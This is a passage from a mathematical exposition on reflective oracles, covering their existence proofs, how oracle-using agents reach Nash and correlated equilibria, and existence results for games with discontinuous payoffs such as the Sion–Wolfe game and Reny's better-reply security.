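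For C, which waits for the answer 0 to a query about itself, the equation is (1 − x)(1 − eval(C)) = 0. If x were below 1, eval(C) would be 1. Since 1 is above the threshold of 1/2, x would then have to be 1, which is a contradiction. So x = 1, C runs forever, and eval(C) can be anything from 1/2 to 1.

### How the missing probability is divided

The machine M from earlier returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. If it runs forever by entering a state S that leads back to itself, the rule for S is eval(S) = eval(S), which any number satisfies. The rules for the other steps then give eval(M) = 0.3 + 0.2 · eval(S), so eval(S) determines how much of the 0.2 probability of running forever counts towards the output 1.

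Every machine that enters S uses the same value of eval(S). *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) goes further and describes the oracle as treating a machine the same as any machine that runs it. The one-step rules guarantee this only if the machine running M enters M's own states. A simulator usually tracks M in its own states, and if M runs forever, the values for those states need not match the values for M's. A program that needs to match eval(M) can instead find it by binary search, querying the oracle about M.

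A machine that predicts a sequence one bit at a time may run forever instead of producing the next bit, and this risk accumulates with each step. If the machine fails to produce the next bit with probability 0.1 at each step, it produces 20 bits with probability of only about 0.12. Dividing the missing probability between the bits 0 and 1 at every step gives a proper probability distribution over infinite sequences, which *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* calls the completion of the machine.

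The fixed point also gives each machine M a single cutoff between the answers 1 and 0. This cutoff is eval(M), the number q used in the binary search. Leike and colleagues use a looser definition that lets the oracle randomise at every threshold from P(M = 1) to 1 − P(M = 0). For a machine that never halts, such an oracle could toss a fair coin at every threshold. Binary search would then end at a uniformly random point between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average of this random point, which here is 1/2.

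The looser definition has a shorter existence proof that doesn't need eval. Let the map require the answer 1 if P(M = 1) > p, require the answer 0 if P(M = 0) > 1 − p, and allow any answer otherwise. If M returns 1 with probability above p, then for some T it returns 1 within T steps with probability above p. This remains true after a small enough change in the oracle, so the graph is closed. Halting probabilities can fall suddenly in the limit, as J's does, but they cannot suddenly rise, and a fall only relaxes the requirements.

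If we also require this map to use a single cutoff, its values are no longer convex. For a machine that runs forever, a cutoff of 0.1 makes the answers at thresholds 1/4 and 3/4 both 0, and a cutoff of 0.9 makes them both 1. The oracle halfway between these two tosses a fair coin at both thresholds, and no single cutoff produces that. The map of Fallenstein and colleagues avoids this problem because it takes eval(M) as part of its input, so the cutoff is already fixed when the map sets the answers.

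Leike and colleagues prove that no single method of deciding which ordinary programs halt works with every reflective oracle, even though the oracle has to answer when a machine runs forever. Suppose some machine gave the right answer about each program with probability above 1/2, whichever reflective oracle it used. A query about this machine with threshold 1/2 would then give the right answer every time. Now choose a reflective oracle that a program can approximate with guesses that eventually settle. By deciding halting, a liar machine could determine when the guesses were close enough, and so compute to within 1/3 the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the liar's query about itself. The liar would use this number instead of the oracle's random answer, so its output would not be random. The oracle would then have to predict that output with certainty, but the liar would return the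 opposite of the prediction, which is a contradiction.

### Leaving some answers unchanged

The second part of the theorem is that for any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and answers all other queries with the same probabilities as O. The proof is the same except that, for queries outside R, the map sets query′(M, p) to O's probability instead of applying the threshold rules. This value is a constant, so it is a single point and doesn't change in the limit, and all the conditions still hold. The first part of the theorem is the case in which R contains every query.

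For example, let M be the self-confirming machine, which returns the oracle's answer to (M, 1/2), and let R contain every query except this one. We can choose the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, 1/2). If we set it to 1/2, one of the three solutions for this machine, O′ is reflective on all queries. If we set it to 0.7, which is not a solution, the theorem still gives an oracle that is reflective on R, but its answer to (M, 1/2) is wrong.

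Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a condition under which the whole oracle is reflective. Suppose the machines in some set query the oracle only about one another, and O already answers all queries about them correctly. We keep these answers and let R contain the queries about all other machines. Changing the answers to queries in R does not affect the machines in the set, so the old answers stay correct. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

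We have a lot of freedom in choosing the oracle's answers about machines that run forever. Let Tₙ be a machine that stores the number n and loops forever without calling the oracle. Any cutoff is correct for Tₙ, so we can choose one for every n and extend these choices to a full reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle works for all of them, because there are uncountably many distributions and only countably many machines.

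We could even set the cutoff for Tₙ to 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and 0 otherwise. A machine with this oracle could solve the ordinary halting problem by asking about Tₙ with threshold 1/2. This is consistent with Leike and colleagues' result, which rules out only a method that works with every reflective oracle. We therefore learn little from the existence theorem about how much a particular reflective oracle can compute beyond its answers about machines that halt.

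Benya_Fallenstein's earlier version also lets one fix values of eval in advance, but then the map may send some pairs to the empty set. For example, eval(M) can be set to 0.7 if M loops in a single state, but not if M immediately returns 1. The earlier theorem therefore assumes that, for every pair with the prescribed values, some pair that also has those values satisfies the rules.

### More than two outputs

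A machine that models a player with more than two actions needs more than two outputs. Wyeth and colleagues therefore add a symbol to each query, so that the oracle compares p with the probability that M returns that symbol.

Applying the two-output definition to each symbol separately can give cutoffs that don't sum to 1, so a program can't use them as probabilities. For example, if M runs forever and the symbols are a, b and c, each cutoff could be any number from 0 to 1, so all three could be 0 or all three could be 1. This problem doesn't arise with two outputs, because the oracle has only one cutoff q, and the other output gets probability 1 − q.

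The new definition therefore requires the cutoffs of each machine to add up to 1, and each cutoff to be at least the probability that the machine returns the corresponding symbol. Suppose that M returns a with probability 0.3, b with probability 0.2 and c with probability 0.1, and runs forever with probability 0.4. The cutoffs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are then acceptable. The acceptable cutoffs form a small triangle inside the triangle of all probability distributions over a, b and c. Its corners are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), each of which gives all of the missing 0.4 to one symbol.

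To prove that such an oracle exists, Wyeth and colleagues let eval(M) be a probability distribution over the symbols, which is a point in a simplex, instead of a number from 0 to 1. The space has to be restricted to probability distributions from the start because, for a machine that loops in a single state, the rule eval(M) = eval(M) would otherwise allow a fixed point whose coordinates don't add up to 1. The function query needs no such restriction, because the threshold rules make its answers agree with eval at a fixed point.

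A product of simplices is compact and convex, so the domain still satisfies the conditions of Fan's theorem. The proof that the map never has an empty value needs new work, because eval′(M) must now stay in the simplex. When M halts with a symbol, eval′(M) is the corner that gives this symbol probability 1. When M tosses a coin or calls the oracle, eval′(M) is a weighted average of two points of the simplex, which lies in the simplex by convexity. If M halts with an invalid output, eval′(M) can be any point of the simplex. The arguments for the closed graph and the bounds on eval then work as before, one symbol at a time.

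A two-output oracle is also enough if we write each symbol as a string of bits. In *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, each machine receives the bits so far as input and returns only the next one. The oracle gives the conditional probability of each bit, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string. The construction by Wyeth and colleagues allows direct queries about symbols, but its existence proof is slightly longer.

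The construction also covers machines with different kinds of output. For example, an agent's program returns actions, while its environment's program returns observations. The agent's program may query an oracle about the environment's program, which may query an oracle about the agent's. The answers of the oracle for actions can therefore depend on those of the oracle for observations, and vice versa, so one fixed point has to determine both oracles.

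Wyeth and colleagues therefore assign each symbol a type and require the cutoffs to add up to 1 within each type. For every machine, eval(M) contains one probability distribution over actions and another over observations, and the set of such pairs is again compact and convex. The symbol in a query determines which distribution the query is about. An output of the wrong type counts as running forever. If a machine returns the action "left" with probability 0.6 and the observation "red" with probability 0.4, the 0.4 counts as missing in a query about the machine's actions. The cutoff for "left" is then at least 0.6, and the oracle can divide the remaining 0.4 among the actions in any way.

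## Translating between oracles and equilibria

A player with two actions needs to know which one has the higher expected payoff, and a reflective oracle reports whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the payoff comparison into an oracle query, so agents with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium. They also turn finite sets of queries into games, so Nash's theorem implies that an oracle exists for those queries.

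### An agent that makes one query

Suppose an agent has to choose action 0 or action 1. A program W models the agent's environment by taking an action as input and returning an outcome. W can toss coins, consult the oracle and contain other agents. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W can start by drawing one of several hypotheses at random. A table assigns each outcome a utility from 0 to 1, and u(0) and u(1) are the expected utilities of the two actions.

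The agent can't estimate these by running W many times, because W may contain another agent that does the same, and then neither would finish. It uses a machine E instead. E runs W once with action 1 and once with action 0, subtracts the second utility from the first, adds 1 and halves the result, which gives a number from 0 to 1. E then tosses a coin with this probability of heads and returns 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The probability that E returns 1 is

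v = (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

which is above 1/2 if action 1 is better and below 1/2 if action 0 is better.

The agent makes the query (E, 1/2) and takes the oracle's answer as its action. It maximises expected utility exactly when the oracle is reflective on this query. To maximise, it must always take action 1 if u(1) > u(0) and always take action 0 if u(1) < u(0), and it may randomise if the two are equal. The definition of a reflective oracle sets the same conditions in terms of v: the oracle must answer 1 if v > 1/2 and 0 if v < 1/2, and it may randomise if v = 1/2.

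For example, suppose action 0 earns $20 (utility 1) and action 1 earns $15 (utility 0.75). Then v = (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so a reflective oracle always answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

The agent passes E's code to the oracle instead of running E, so it halts after a single call, however complicated W is. Other agents can therefore run this agent's program inside their own models of the world without starting an endless loop.

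### Several agents

Now let n agents of this kind share an environment. Agent i's machine Eᵢ tries each of i's actions and runs the other agents' programs to get their actions. Those programs contain the code of their own machines, which in turn run agent i's program. Kleene's recursion theorem allows this circular reference.

Let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2). Agent i takes action 1 with this probability, so xᵢ is its mixed strategy. Because oracle calls are independent, the other agents' actions in Eᵢ's simulations follow their actual mixed strategies, so the result for one agent applies to each of them. The oracle is reflective on all n queries exactly when every xᵢ is a best response to the others, that is, when (x₁, …, xₙ) is a Nash equilibrium. According to *Probabilistic oracle machines and Nash equilibria*, this equivalence was first argued in an online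 comment, and Christiano had suggested this kind of oracle in another.

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and rescale the payoffs so that the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If Odd plays heads with probability b, Even earns b on average with heads and 1 − b with tails. Even's machine therefore returns 1 with probability

(b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b.

If Even plays heads with probability a, the same calculation for Odd gives 1 − a. So Even is in effect asking whether Odd plays heads more than half the time, and Odd is asking whether Even plays heads less than half the time. The correct answers are the players' best responses, so the only solution is again a = b = 1/2. Neither agent's program tosses a coin, so all the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

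We can do the same for games in which the two players are interchangeable. In this table, y is the probability that the other agent takes action 1. The payoffs in HiLo are halved to fit between 0 and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0.

| Game | Action 1 | v | Equilibria, as probabilities of action 1 |
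|---|---|---|---|
| HiLo | high | (1 + 3y)/4 | (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3), (1, 1) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate | 1/3 | (0, 0) |
| Both get 1 if they choose differently, otherwise 0 | A | 1 − y | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) |

If both agents run the same program, they make the same query, so y = x. In the last game, E then returns 1 with probability 1 − x, as the liar machine does, and the only solution is x = 1/2. To reach an equilibrium in which one agent chooses A and the other chooses B, the agents need to make different queries. Writing a different player number into each program is enough to make the queries different.

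### More actions and more moves

An agent with more than two actions can use the oracle to compare them two at a time. It compares actions 0 and 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on, so n actions take n − 1 calls. The current winner is at least as good as every action tested so far, because the oracle randomises only between equally good actions.

Such an agent can still play any mixture of its best actions. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the equilibrium gives each action a probability of 1/3. The oracle can select rock or paper with equal probability, then select scissors over that action with probability 1/3. The agent therefore plays rock and paper with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 each.

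An agent that calculates each action's expected utility until it can see which is highest may never finish, because, as Wyeth and colleagues point out, actions can be tied. No finite precision can establish that two actions are equally good, but the oracle always answers, even when there is a tie.

The same comparison works in games with many moves. After each history of play, the agent compares the total reward it can expect from each action if it plays optimally afterwards. Leike and colleagues discount later rewards so that the total is finite and the distant future contributes little. A machine with the oracle can approximate these totals to any precision, and another machine like E converts their difference into a probability. If every agent knows the others' programs, they play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response even after histories that never occur.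 Leike and colleagues note that an optimal strategy that doesn't randomise always exists, but that machines with the oracle typically can't compute it.

### Causal reasoning

To evaluate an action, E substitutes it for the output of the agent's program and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. This is the approach of causal decision theory, in which the probabilities of outcomes depend on an action causally and not merely as evidence (*Causal Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

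The difference matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent's opponent runs the same program, the agent could treat its own cooperation as evidence that the opponent cooperates too. This evidence doesn't affect E, because changing one agent's action doesn't change the other's. In the table, v is 1/3 whatever the opponent does, so every reflective oracle makes both agents defect.

The *MIRIx Stanford report*, from a 2015 workshop, describes an attempt to define an evidential equilibrium that would allow mutual cooperation. A commenter objected that the definition accepts far too many outcomes. An outcome qualifies if, for each alternative action, some possible reply would leave the player no better off, however unlikely that reply is. The report's author agreed that the definition was probably wrong.

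Fallenstein and colleagues compare the conditions on their oracle with self-ratification, a requirement that the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the highest expected utility, judged causally, after the agent treats its own choice of that action as evidence. Suppose the players in Matching Pennies can predict each other accurately. If Even decides on heads, that is evidence that Odd has foreseen it and will show tails, in which case Even would do better with tails. Heads is therefore not self-ratifying, and neither is tails, but tossing a fair coin is.

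Reflective oracles address an old puzzle about mixed strategies. Expected utility alone gives an indifferent player no reason to choose the equilibrium mixture. *Comments on McClennen*, a reply to the philosopher Edward McClennen, calls it strange that the standard theory still recommends one particular mixture, and observes that only the equilibrium strategy is self-ratifying. An agent with a reflective oracle makes one query instead of choosing a mixture, and the requirement that all the oracle's answers be correct together determines the probabilities.

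### The oracle's choice of equilibrium

Every Nash equilibrium of a finite game comes from some reflective oracle. For a game with two actions per player, we fix an equilibrium and have the oracle answer 1 to each query (Eᵢ, 1/2) with the probability that player i takes action 1. These answers are correct because the strategies are best responses to each other. The machines Eᵢ query the oracle only about each other, so the second part of the existence theorem lets us extend these answers to a full reflective oracle.

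This assumes that the payoffs don't depend on the oracle. If the environment consults the oracle about something else, a different oracle may give the agents a different game.

HiLo has three equilibria, so a reflective oracle can make Ann and Bob both choose high, both choose low, or each choose high with probability 1/3. Many oracles lead to the same equilibrium, since they can differ on unrelated queries. The oracle determines which equilibrium Ann and Bob play, so they need to use the same oracle. If Ann's oracle selected the equilibrium where both choose high and Bob's selected the one where both choose low, Ann would choose high, Bob would choose low, and both would get nothing.

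Some reflective oracles select equilibria that look unreasonable. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. The *MIRIx Stanford report* excludes such cases by adding a little noise to every oracle call and letting the noise shrink to zero. With noise, the other player chooses A at least occasionally, so A is strictly better than B and the oracle has to select it.

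*Cooperative oracles introduction* proposes choosing a reflective oracle whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other reflective oracle would make one player better off without making another worse off. In HiLo, both players would choose high. If two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma each match the other's probability of cooperating, any shared probability is a fixed point, and the proposal selects probability 1.

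Every reflective oracle is Pareto optimal under the ordinary definition, because for every program with some utility function there is another with the opposite one, so that definition can't be used to choose between them. The proposal therefore ignores the preferences of programs that the players' programs don't refer to. It can't improve the outcome for the agents that defect in the table, because their game has only one equilibrium.

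We can't average two reflective oracles to get a compromise. In HiLo, averaging the oracle for high with the oracle for low would make each player choose high with probability 1/2, independently of the other, which is not an equilibrium. If they could follow a shared coin toss, they would always match and get 1.5 on average. The workshop participants tried drawing the whole oracle at random, so that its answers could be correlated, but their agents still reasoned causally. An agent told to choose low would ignore what this implies about the other player's choice, expect high and low to be equally likely, and prefer high.

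*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* solves this by requiring each answer to be correct conditional on the oracle having given it. An agent told to choose low then knows that the other will choose low too, so it has no reason to deviate. Such outcomes are called correlated equilibria, and averages of these random oracles are also valid. The approach requires that a query not depend on the probabilities of its own answers, which excludes the liar machine.

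### From queries to a game

To translate in the other direction, Fallenstein and colleagues start with a set of n queries (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ). The set must be closed, meaning that its machines consult the oracle only about queries in the set, and bounded, meaning that no machine makes more than a fixed number B of oracle calls. The resulting game has n(2B + 1) players, each with actions 0 and 1.

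Each query has a main player, who chooses action 1 with probability xᵢ, which represents the probability that the oracle answers 1. Action 0 gives the main player a payoff of pᵢ, and action 1 should give an expected payoff of vᵢ, the probability that Mᵢ returns 1. The main player's best response is then action 1 if vᵢ > pᵢ, action 0 if vᵢ < pᵢ, and any mixture of the two if they are equal, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires.

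Since Mᵢ makes at most B calls, we can list every way in which the answers might come out and write vᵢ as a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ. For the machine that returns 1 if two calls about itself both give 0, for example, the polynomial is

v = (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x².

The game includes B copies of each main player to supply terms such as x². If two copies each choose 1 with probability x, independently, the product of their actions averages x². The main player's own action can't supply this term, because an action is either 0 or 1 and so equals its own square, which averages x. The payoff for action 1 is the sum of the coefficients of the polynomial's terms whose assigned copies all choose 1. In the example, this payoff is 1, minus 2 if the first copy chooses 1, plus 1 if both copies do.

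Something has to make the copies choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. Each copy therefore plays a variant of Matching Pennies against its own auxiliary player, with the copy's payoff first in each cell:

| | Auxiliary: 0 | Auxiliary: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main 0, copy 0** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Main 0, copy 1** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Main 1, copy 0** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Main 1, copy 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

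The copy receives a payoff of 1 if it matches the auxiliary player and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player receives 1 if it matches the main player and the copy does not, and 0 otherwise. Let x and c be the probabilities that the main player and the copy choose 1. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is (1 − x)c from choosing 0 and x(1 − c) from choosing 1, so choosing 0 is better by c − x. If c were above x, the auxiliary player would choose 0 and the copy would match it, making c = 0, which cannot be above x. If c were below x, both would choose 1, making c = 1, which cannot be below x. So c = x in every equilibrium.

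The main players' strategies in any equilibrium therefore give correct answers to all n queries. Conversely, any correct answers give an equilibrium if the copies use the same probabilities as their main players and the auxiliary players toss fair coins. For finite, closed, bounded sets, Nash's theorem is thus enough to prove that correct answers exist, and any algorithm that finds equilibria will also find correct answers.

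The machine with two calls gives a five-player game. If its threshold is 1/2, then in every equilibrium the main player chooses 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2, the irrational value found earlier.

Translating a game into queries and back makes it larger. In Matching Pennies, each agent's machine E runs the opponent's program twice, so n = 2 and B = 2, and the new game has ten players instead of two.

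### The liar machine as a game

The liar machine with threshold 1/2 makes one call about itself, so its game has a main player, one copy and one auxiliary player. The machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x. The main player's payoff is therefore 1 minus the copy's action for action 1, and 1/2 for action 0.

Since the copy chooses action 1 with probability x, action 1 earns 1 − x on average. Comparing this with the 1/2 from action 0 gives x = 1/2, as before, so the copy also chooses action 1 half the time. The auxiliary player has to mix evenly too, because otherwise the copy would prefer one of its actions.

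The game wouldn't work without the copy. If action 1 paid 1 minus the main player's own action, it would always pay 0, so the main player would always choose action 0 and get 1/2. The oracle would then always answer 0, and the liar machine would always return 1.

For the self-confirming machine, the main player's payoff from action 1 equals the copy's action. The main player's equilibrium strategies are 0, 1/2 and 1, the three solutions found earlier. At x = 1, the auxiliary player's payoff is 0 whatever it does, and choosing 1 is optimal for the copy as long as the auxiliary player chooses 1 with probability at least 1/2. Infinitely many equilibria of the game therefore correspond to the same oracle answer.

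### Infinitely many queries

The finite construction doesn't give a complete reflective oracle, which has to answer infinitely many queries. It also doesn't cover the machines Mₙ that each query the oracle about Mₙ₊₁, because no finite closed set contains any of them. The machine J, which repeats a query until the answer is 1, can make any number of calls, so its output probability need not be a polynomial.

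We can fill these gaps by taking a limit. We first list all queries (M, p). For each whole number T, we make a finite game by stopping every machine after T steps, counting an unfinished run as an output of 0, and having the oracle answer 0 to every query after the first T. An equilibrium of this game gives an oracle O_T that answers the first T queries correctly for the shortened machines. Let v_T(M) be the probability that the shortened M returns 1 when it uses O_T.

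The diagonal argument for infinite lists gives a subsequence along which all the oracles' answers and all the numbers v_T(M) converge. Let O be the limit of the oracles and q the limit of v_T(M). If p < q, then v_T(M) is eventually above p, so O_T answers 1 to (M, p), and so does O. If p > q, the same argument shows that O answers 0.

The last step is to check that q is an acceptable cutoff. If M returns 1 with probability above r when it runs with O, then the probability that it returns 1 within some fixed number of steps is also above r. Those steps involve only finitely many queries, so the same is true with O_T when T is large, and q is at least r. This holds for every such r, so q is at least the probability that M returns 1. The same argument for the output 0 shows that q is at most 1 minus the probability that M returns 0. So O satisfies the extended definition, including for machines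 that may run forever. The proof uses Nash's theorem and compactness in place of Fan's theorem.

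## Games whose payoffs jump

The Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives an equilibrium for games with a continuum of actions if the payoffs are continuous. But payoffs often jump. For example, a shop that lowers its price by a cent may take every customer from a rival. Nash's argument can then fail, and some games with such jumps have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

### A choice with no maximum

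Suppose one player chooses a number x from 0 to 1 and receives x if it is below 1, but nothing if it is 1. No choice is best, because for every number below 1 there is a larger one that is also below 1. Mixing doesn't help, because every payoff is below 1. The average payoff of any mixed strategy is therefore also below 1, and some single number pays more than that average.

The mixed strategies still form a compact convex set, and the expected payoff is still linear in the player's mixture. But the set of best responses is empty, so Kakutani's theorem and its extensions don't apply. As the choices 1 − 1/n tend to 1, their payoffs do too, but the payoff at 1 is zero.

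The player can still get as close to 1 as they like. In an ε-equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by switching, so choosing 1 − ε is an ε-equilibrium of this game. Some other games have no ε-equilibrium either.

### The Sion–Wolfe game

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published such a game in 1957. Two commanders each divide one unit of force between a northern and a southern battlefield, and the larger force wins each battle. One commander, the minimizer, also has half a unit that cannot leave the south. The other, the maximizer, sends x north, and the minimizer sends y north. The maximizer wins in the north if x > y, and in the south if 1 − x > 3/2 − y, which means y > x + 1/2. After adding a constant, the minimizer pays the maximizer the following amounts:

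| Result for the maximizer | Condition | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| wins one battle | y < x or y > x + 1/2 | 1 |
| ties one and loses the other | y = x or y = x + 1/2 | 0 |
| loses both | x < y < x + 1/2 | −1 |

Every finite zero-sum game has a value, an average payment that one player can guarantee to receive and the other can guarantee not to exceed. The Sion–Wolfe game has no value, because the maximizer can guarantee at most 1/3, while the minimizer cannot guarantee to pay less than 3/7 (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026, *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*).

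The maximizer can guarantee an average of 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. No mixed strategy guarantees more. Let A be the probability that the maximizer chooses a number below 1/2. Only those numbers win against y = 1, so this reply limits the average payment to A. The minimizer can also choose y below 1/2 but so close to it that the maximizer's number is very unlikely to fall between them. The maximizer then loses with probability close to A and wins otherwise, for an average of about 1 − 2A. The smaller of A and 1 − 2A is at most 1/3.

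The minimizer limits the payment to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. No other mixed strategy does better for the minimizer, because the maximizer can reply by choosing 0 with probability 2/7, a number just under 1/2 with probability 1/7, and 1 with probability 4/7. For any given y, this reply earns at least 3/7 once the middle number is close enough to 1/2.

In both arguments the player who replies can get closer to 1/2 than the player who has already committed. Aspect and Ewerhart separate the cases by making one or both players use a grid of evenly spaced numbers that includes 1/2. A player who can choose any number gets closer than a player on the grid:

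| Closer to 1/2 from below | Value | Maximizer's strategy | Minimizer's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimizer | 1/3 | 0 (1/3), 1 (2/3) | just under 1/2 (1/3), 1 (2/3) |
| neither | 2/5 | 0 (1/5), just under 1/2 (1/5), 1 (3/5) | just under 1/2 (1/5), 1/2 (1/5), 1 (3/5) |
| maximizer | 3/7 | 0 (2/7), just under 1/2 (1/7), 1 (4/7) | just under 1/2 (1/7), 1/2 (2/7), 1 (4/7) |

If the game had an ε-equilibrium, the two players' guarantees would differ by at most 2ε. They differ by 2/21, so there is no ε-equilibrium when ε is below 1/21. This result depends on the exact size of the minimizer's head start. The game has a value of 1/3 if the head start is between 1/2 and 1, and a value of 1/2 if it is between 1/3 and 1/2.

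### Limits of finite games

In 1986, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave conditions under which finite approximations lead to an equilibrium. We replace each continuum of actions with a grid, take an equilibrium of the finite game, and make the grid finer. The mixed strategies form a compact set, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges. According to *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026), the limit is an equilibrium if the players' payoffs converge to what the limiting strategies earn and no deviation suddenly becomes more profitable in the limit.

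Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions are, roughly, these:

- Payoffs jump only on a set of lower dimension, such as the line on which two bids are equal.
- The sum of the players' payoffs never drops suddenly in a limit.
- A player whose action is at a jump can move slightly to one side without a noticeable loss.

If one player's payoff drops in the limit, the condition on the sum means that another player's payoff must rise. But that player could have obtained nearly the higher payoff on a fine grid by moving slightly to one side, so the grid strategies were not an equilibrium.

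The one-player game violates the condition on the sum, since its only payoff drops at 1. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the payoffs always add up to zero and the jumps lie on two lines. The problem arises at x = y = 1, where the maximizer gets 0. The maximizer can't go above 1, and any number slightly below 1 earns −1.

These conditions also exclude some games that have an equilibrium. If a player earns 1 for choosing 1/√2 and nothing otherwise, the best choice is obvious, but a grid of fractions never includes it. In 1987 Leo Simon relaxed the approach by requiring only that some sequence of grids lead to an equilibrium.

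*The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (Riane, 2026) uses an extension of Dasgupta and Maskin's result to study a rule that Morocco introduced in 2023 for works and service contracts. The rule sets a reference price halfway between the official cost estimate and the average bid. The bid closest to this price from below wins, and a lottery breaks ties. The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, because a losing bidder can always adjust their bid to win.

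With two bidders, an estimate of 9 and a minimum bid of 0, a higher bid x beats a lower bid y as long as x is at most (y + 18)/3. In one equilibrium, each bidder tosses a coin to decide whether to bid uniformly between 0 and 6 or uniformly between 6 and 8. Every bid from 0 to 8 wins with probability 1/2. For example, a bid of 3 beats lower bids with probability 1/4 and bids above 7, which exceed the reference price, with probability 1/4.

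### Better-reply security

Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, gave a condition that doesn't involve grids. A game is better-reply secure if, whenever combinations of strategies approach one that is not an equilibrium and all the players' payoffs converge, some player has a strategy that earns strictly more than their limiting payoff, even if the others deviate slightly from the limiting combination. Such a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if the strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoffs are quasiconcave, meaning that a strategy between two others never earns less than the worse of them.

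Suppose that two shops sell the same good, at no cost to themselves, to a customer who will pay up to 1. The customer buys from the cheaper shop and tosses a coin if the prices are equal. Against a positive price q, a shop has no best response, because it wants to charge just under q. Nash's argument fails here, but the shops do have an equilibrium, in which both charge 0. Better-reply security lets us prove that one exists without finding it:

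- If the lower price p is positive and the other price is higher, the dearer shop earns nothing. It could earn p/2 by charging p/2, even if p changed slightly.
- If one shop charges 0 and the other charges q > 0, the cheaper shop earns nothing. It could earn q/2 by charging q/2.
- If both charge the same positive price p, nearby prices may give the sale to either shop. But the payoffs then add up to about p, so in any limit at least one shop gets no more than p/2. That shop could earn 0.9p by charging 0.9p, even if the other price changed slightly.

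The proof is by contradiction. If a better-reply secure game had no equilibrium, every combination of strategies would have a neighbourhood and a fixed list of replies, one for each player, such that at every point in the neighbourhood at least one player would gain by switching to their reply. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the strategy space. A partition of unity combines their replies into a continuous map, which has a fixed point. With one player, the fixed point is an average of strategies that all earn more than it does, which contradicts quasiconcavity. With several players, the proof must also handle overlapping neighbourhoods in which different players gain.

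The one-player game is not better-reply secure, because the payoff tends to 1 as x tends to 1, and no strategy earns more than 1.

Many contests have equilibria only in mixed strategies. With mixed strategies, quasiconcavity is automatic because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own mixture, but better-reply security is harder to check. It follows from payoff security and reciprocal upper semicontinuity, two simpler properties that *Efficiency and Equilibria in Games of Optimal Derivative Design* (2011) uses to state Reny's theorem. A game is payoff secure if each player can guarantee nearly their current payoff even when the others deviate slightly. It is reciprocally upper semicontinuous if, whenever one player's payoff jumps down at a limit of strategy profiles, another player's jumps up.

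*On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) shows that neither property is enough on its own. The one-player game is payoff secure, since nobody else can deviate, but there is no other player whose payoff could rise to offset the drop at 1. Carmona also uses the Sion–Wolfe game to show that a game can be payoff secure in pure strategies but not in mixed strategies. At x = y = 1, for instance, the maximizer can secure a win by switching to x = 0, but not every mixed strategy can be protected in this way.

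Contests in which the highest performance wins are easier to handle. In *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer 2026), each player chooses a probability distribution over performance levels at a cost, and ties are broken evenly. All-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bid wins, are a special case. If two bidders compete for a prize of 1 and each bids uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a bid of b wins with probability b and costs b, so every bid in this range earns zero on average.

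Whitmeyer's proof uses a version of Reny's condition for symmetric games, which we need to check only when all players use the same distribution F. If F is not an equilibrium, some deviation earns more against it. This deviation may put positive probability on a single level and so risk a tie, but we can spread that probability over slightly higher levels. The player is then at least as likely to win, and the cost hardly changes. The new deviation almost surely avoids ties, so its payoff varies continuously with F. The players' payoffs when they all use F also vary continuously, because a tie doesn't change the total prize. The new deviation therefore stays profitable when the opponents' distribution changes slightly.

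Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, apply Reny's theorem to producers who compete for places in a recommendation system. McLennan and colleagues (2011), in *Games With Discontinuous Payoffs*, weaken the theorem's conditions and apply the more general result to games in which people choose where to live, similar to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation.

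### Letting the solution break ties

In 1990, Simon and William Zame instead let the payoff at a jump be part of the solution when the model doesn't fully determine what happens there.

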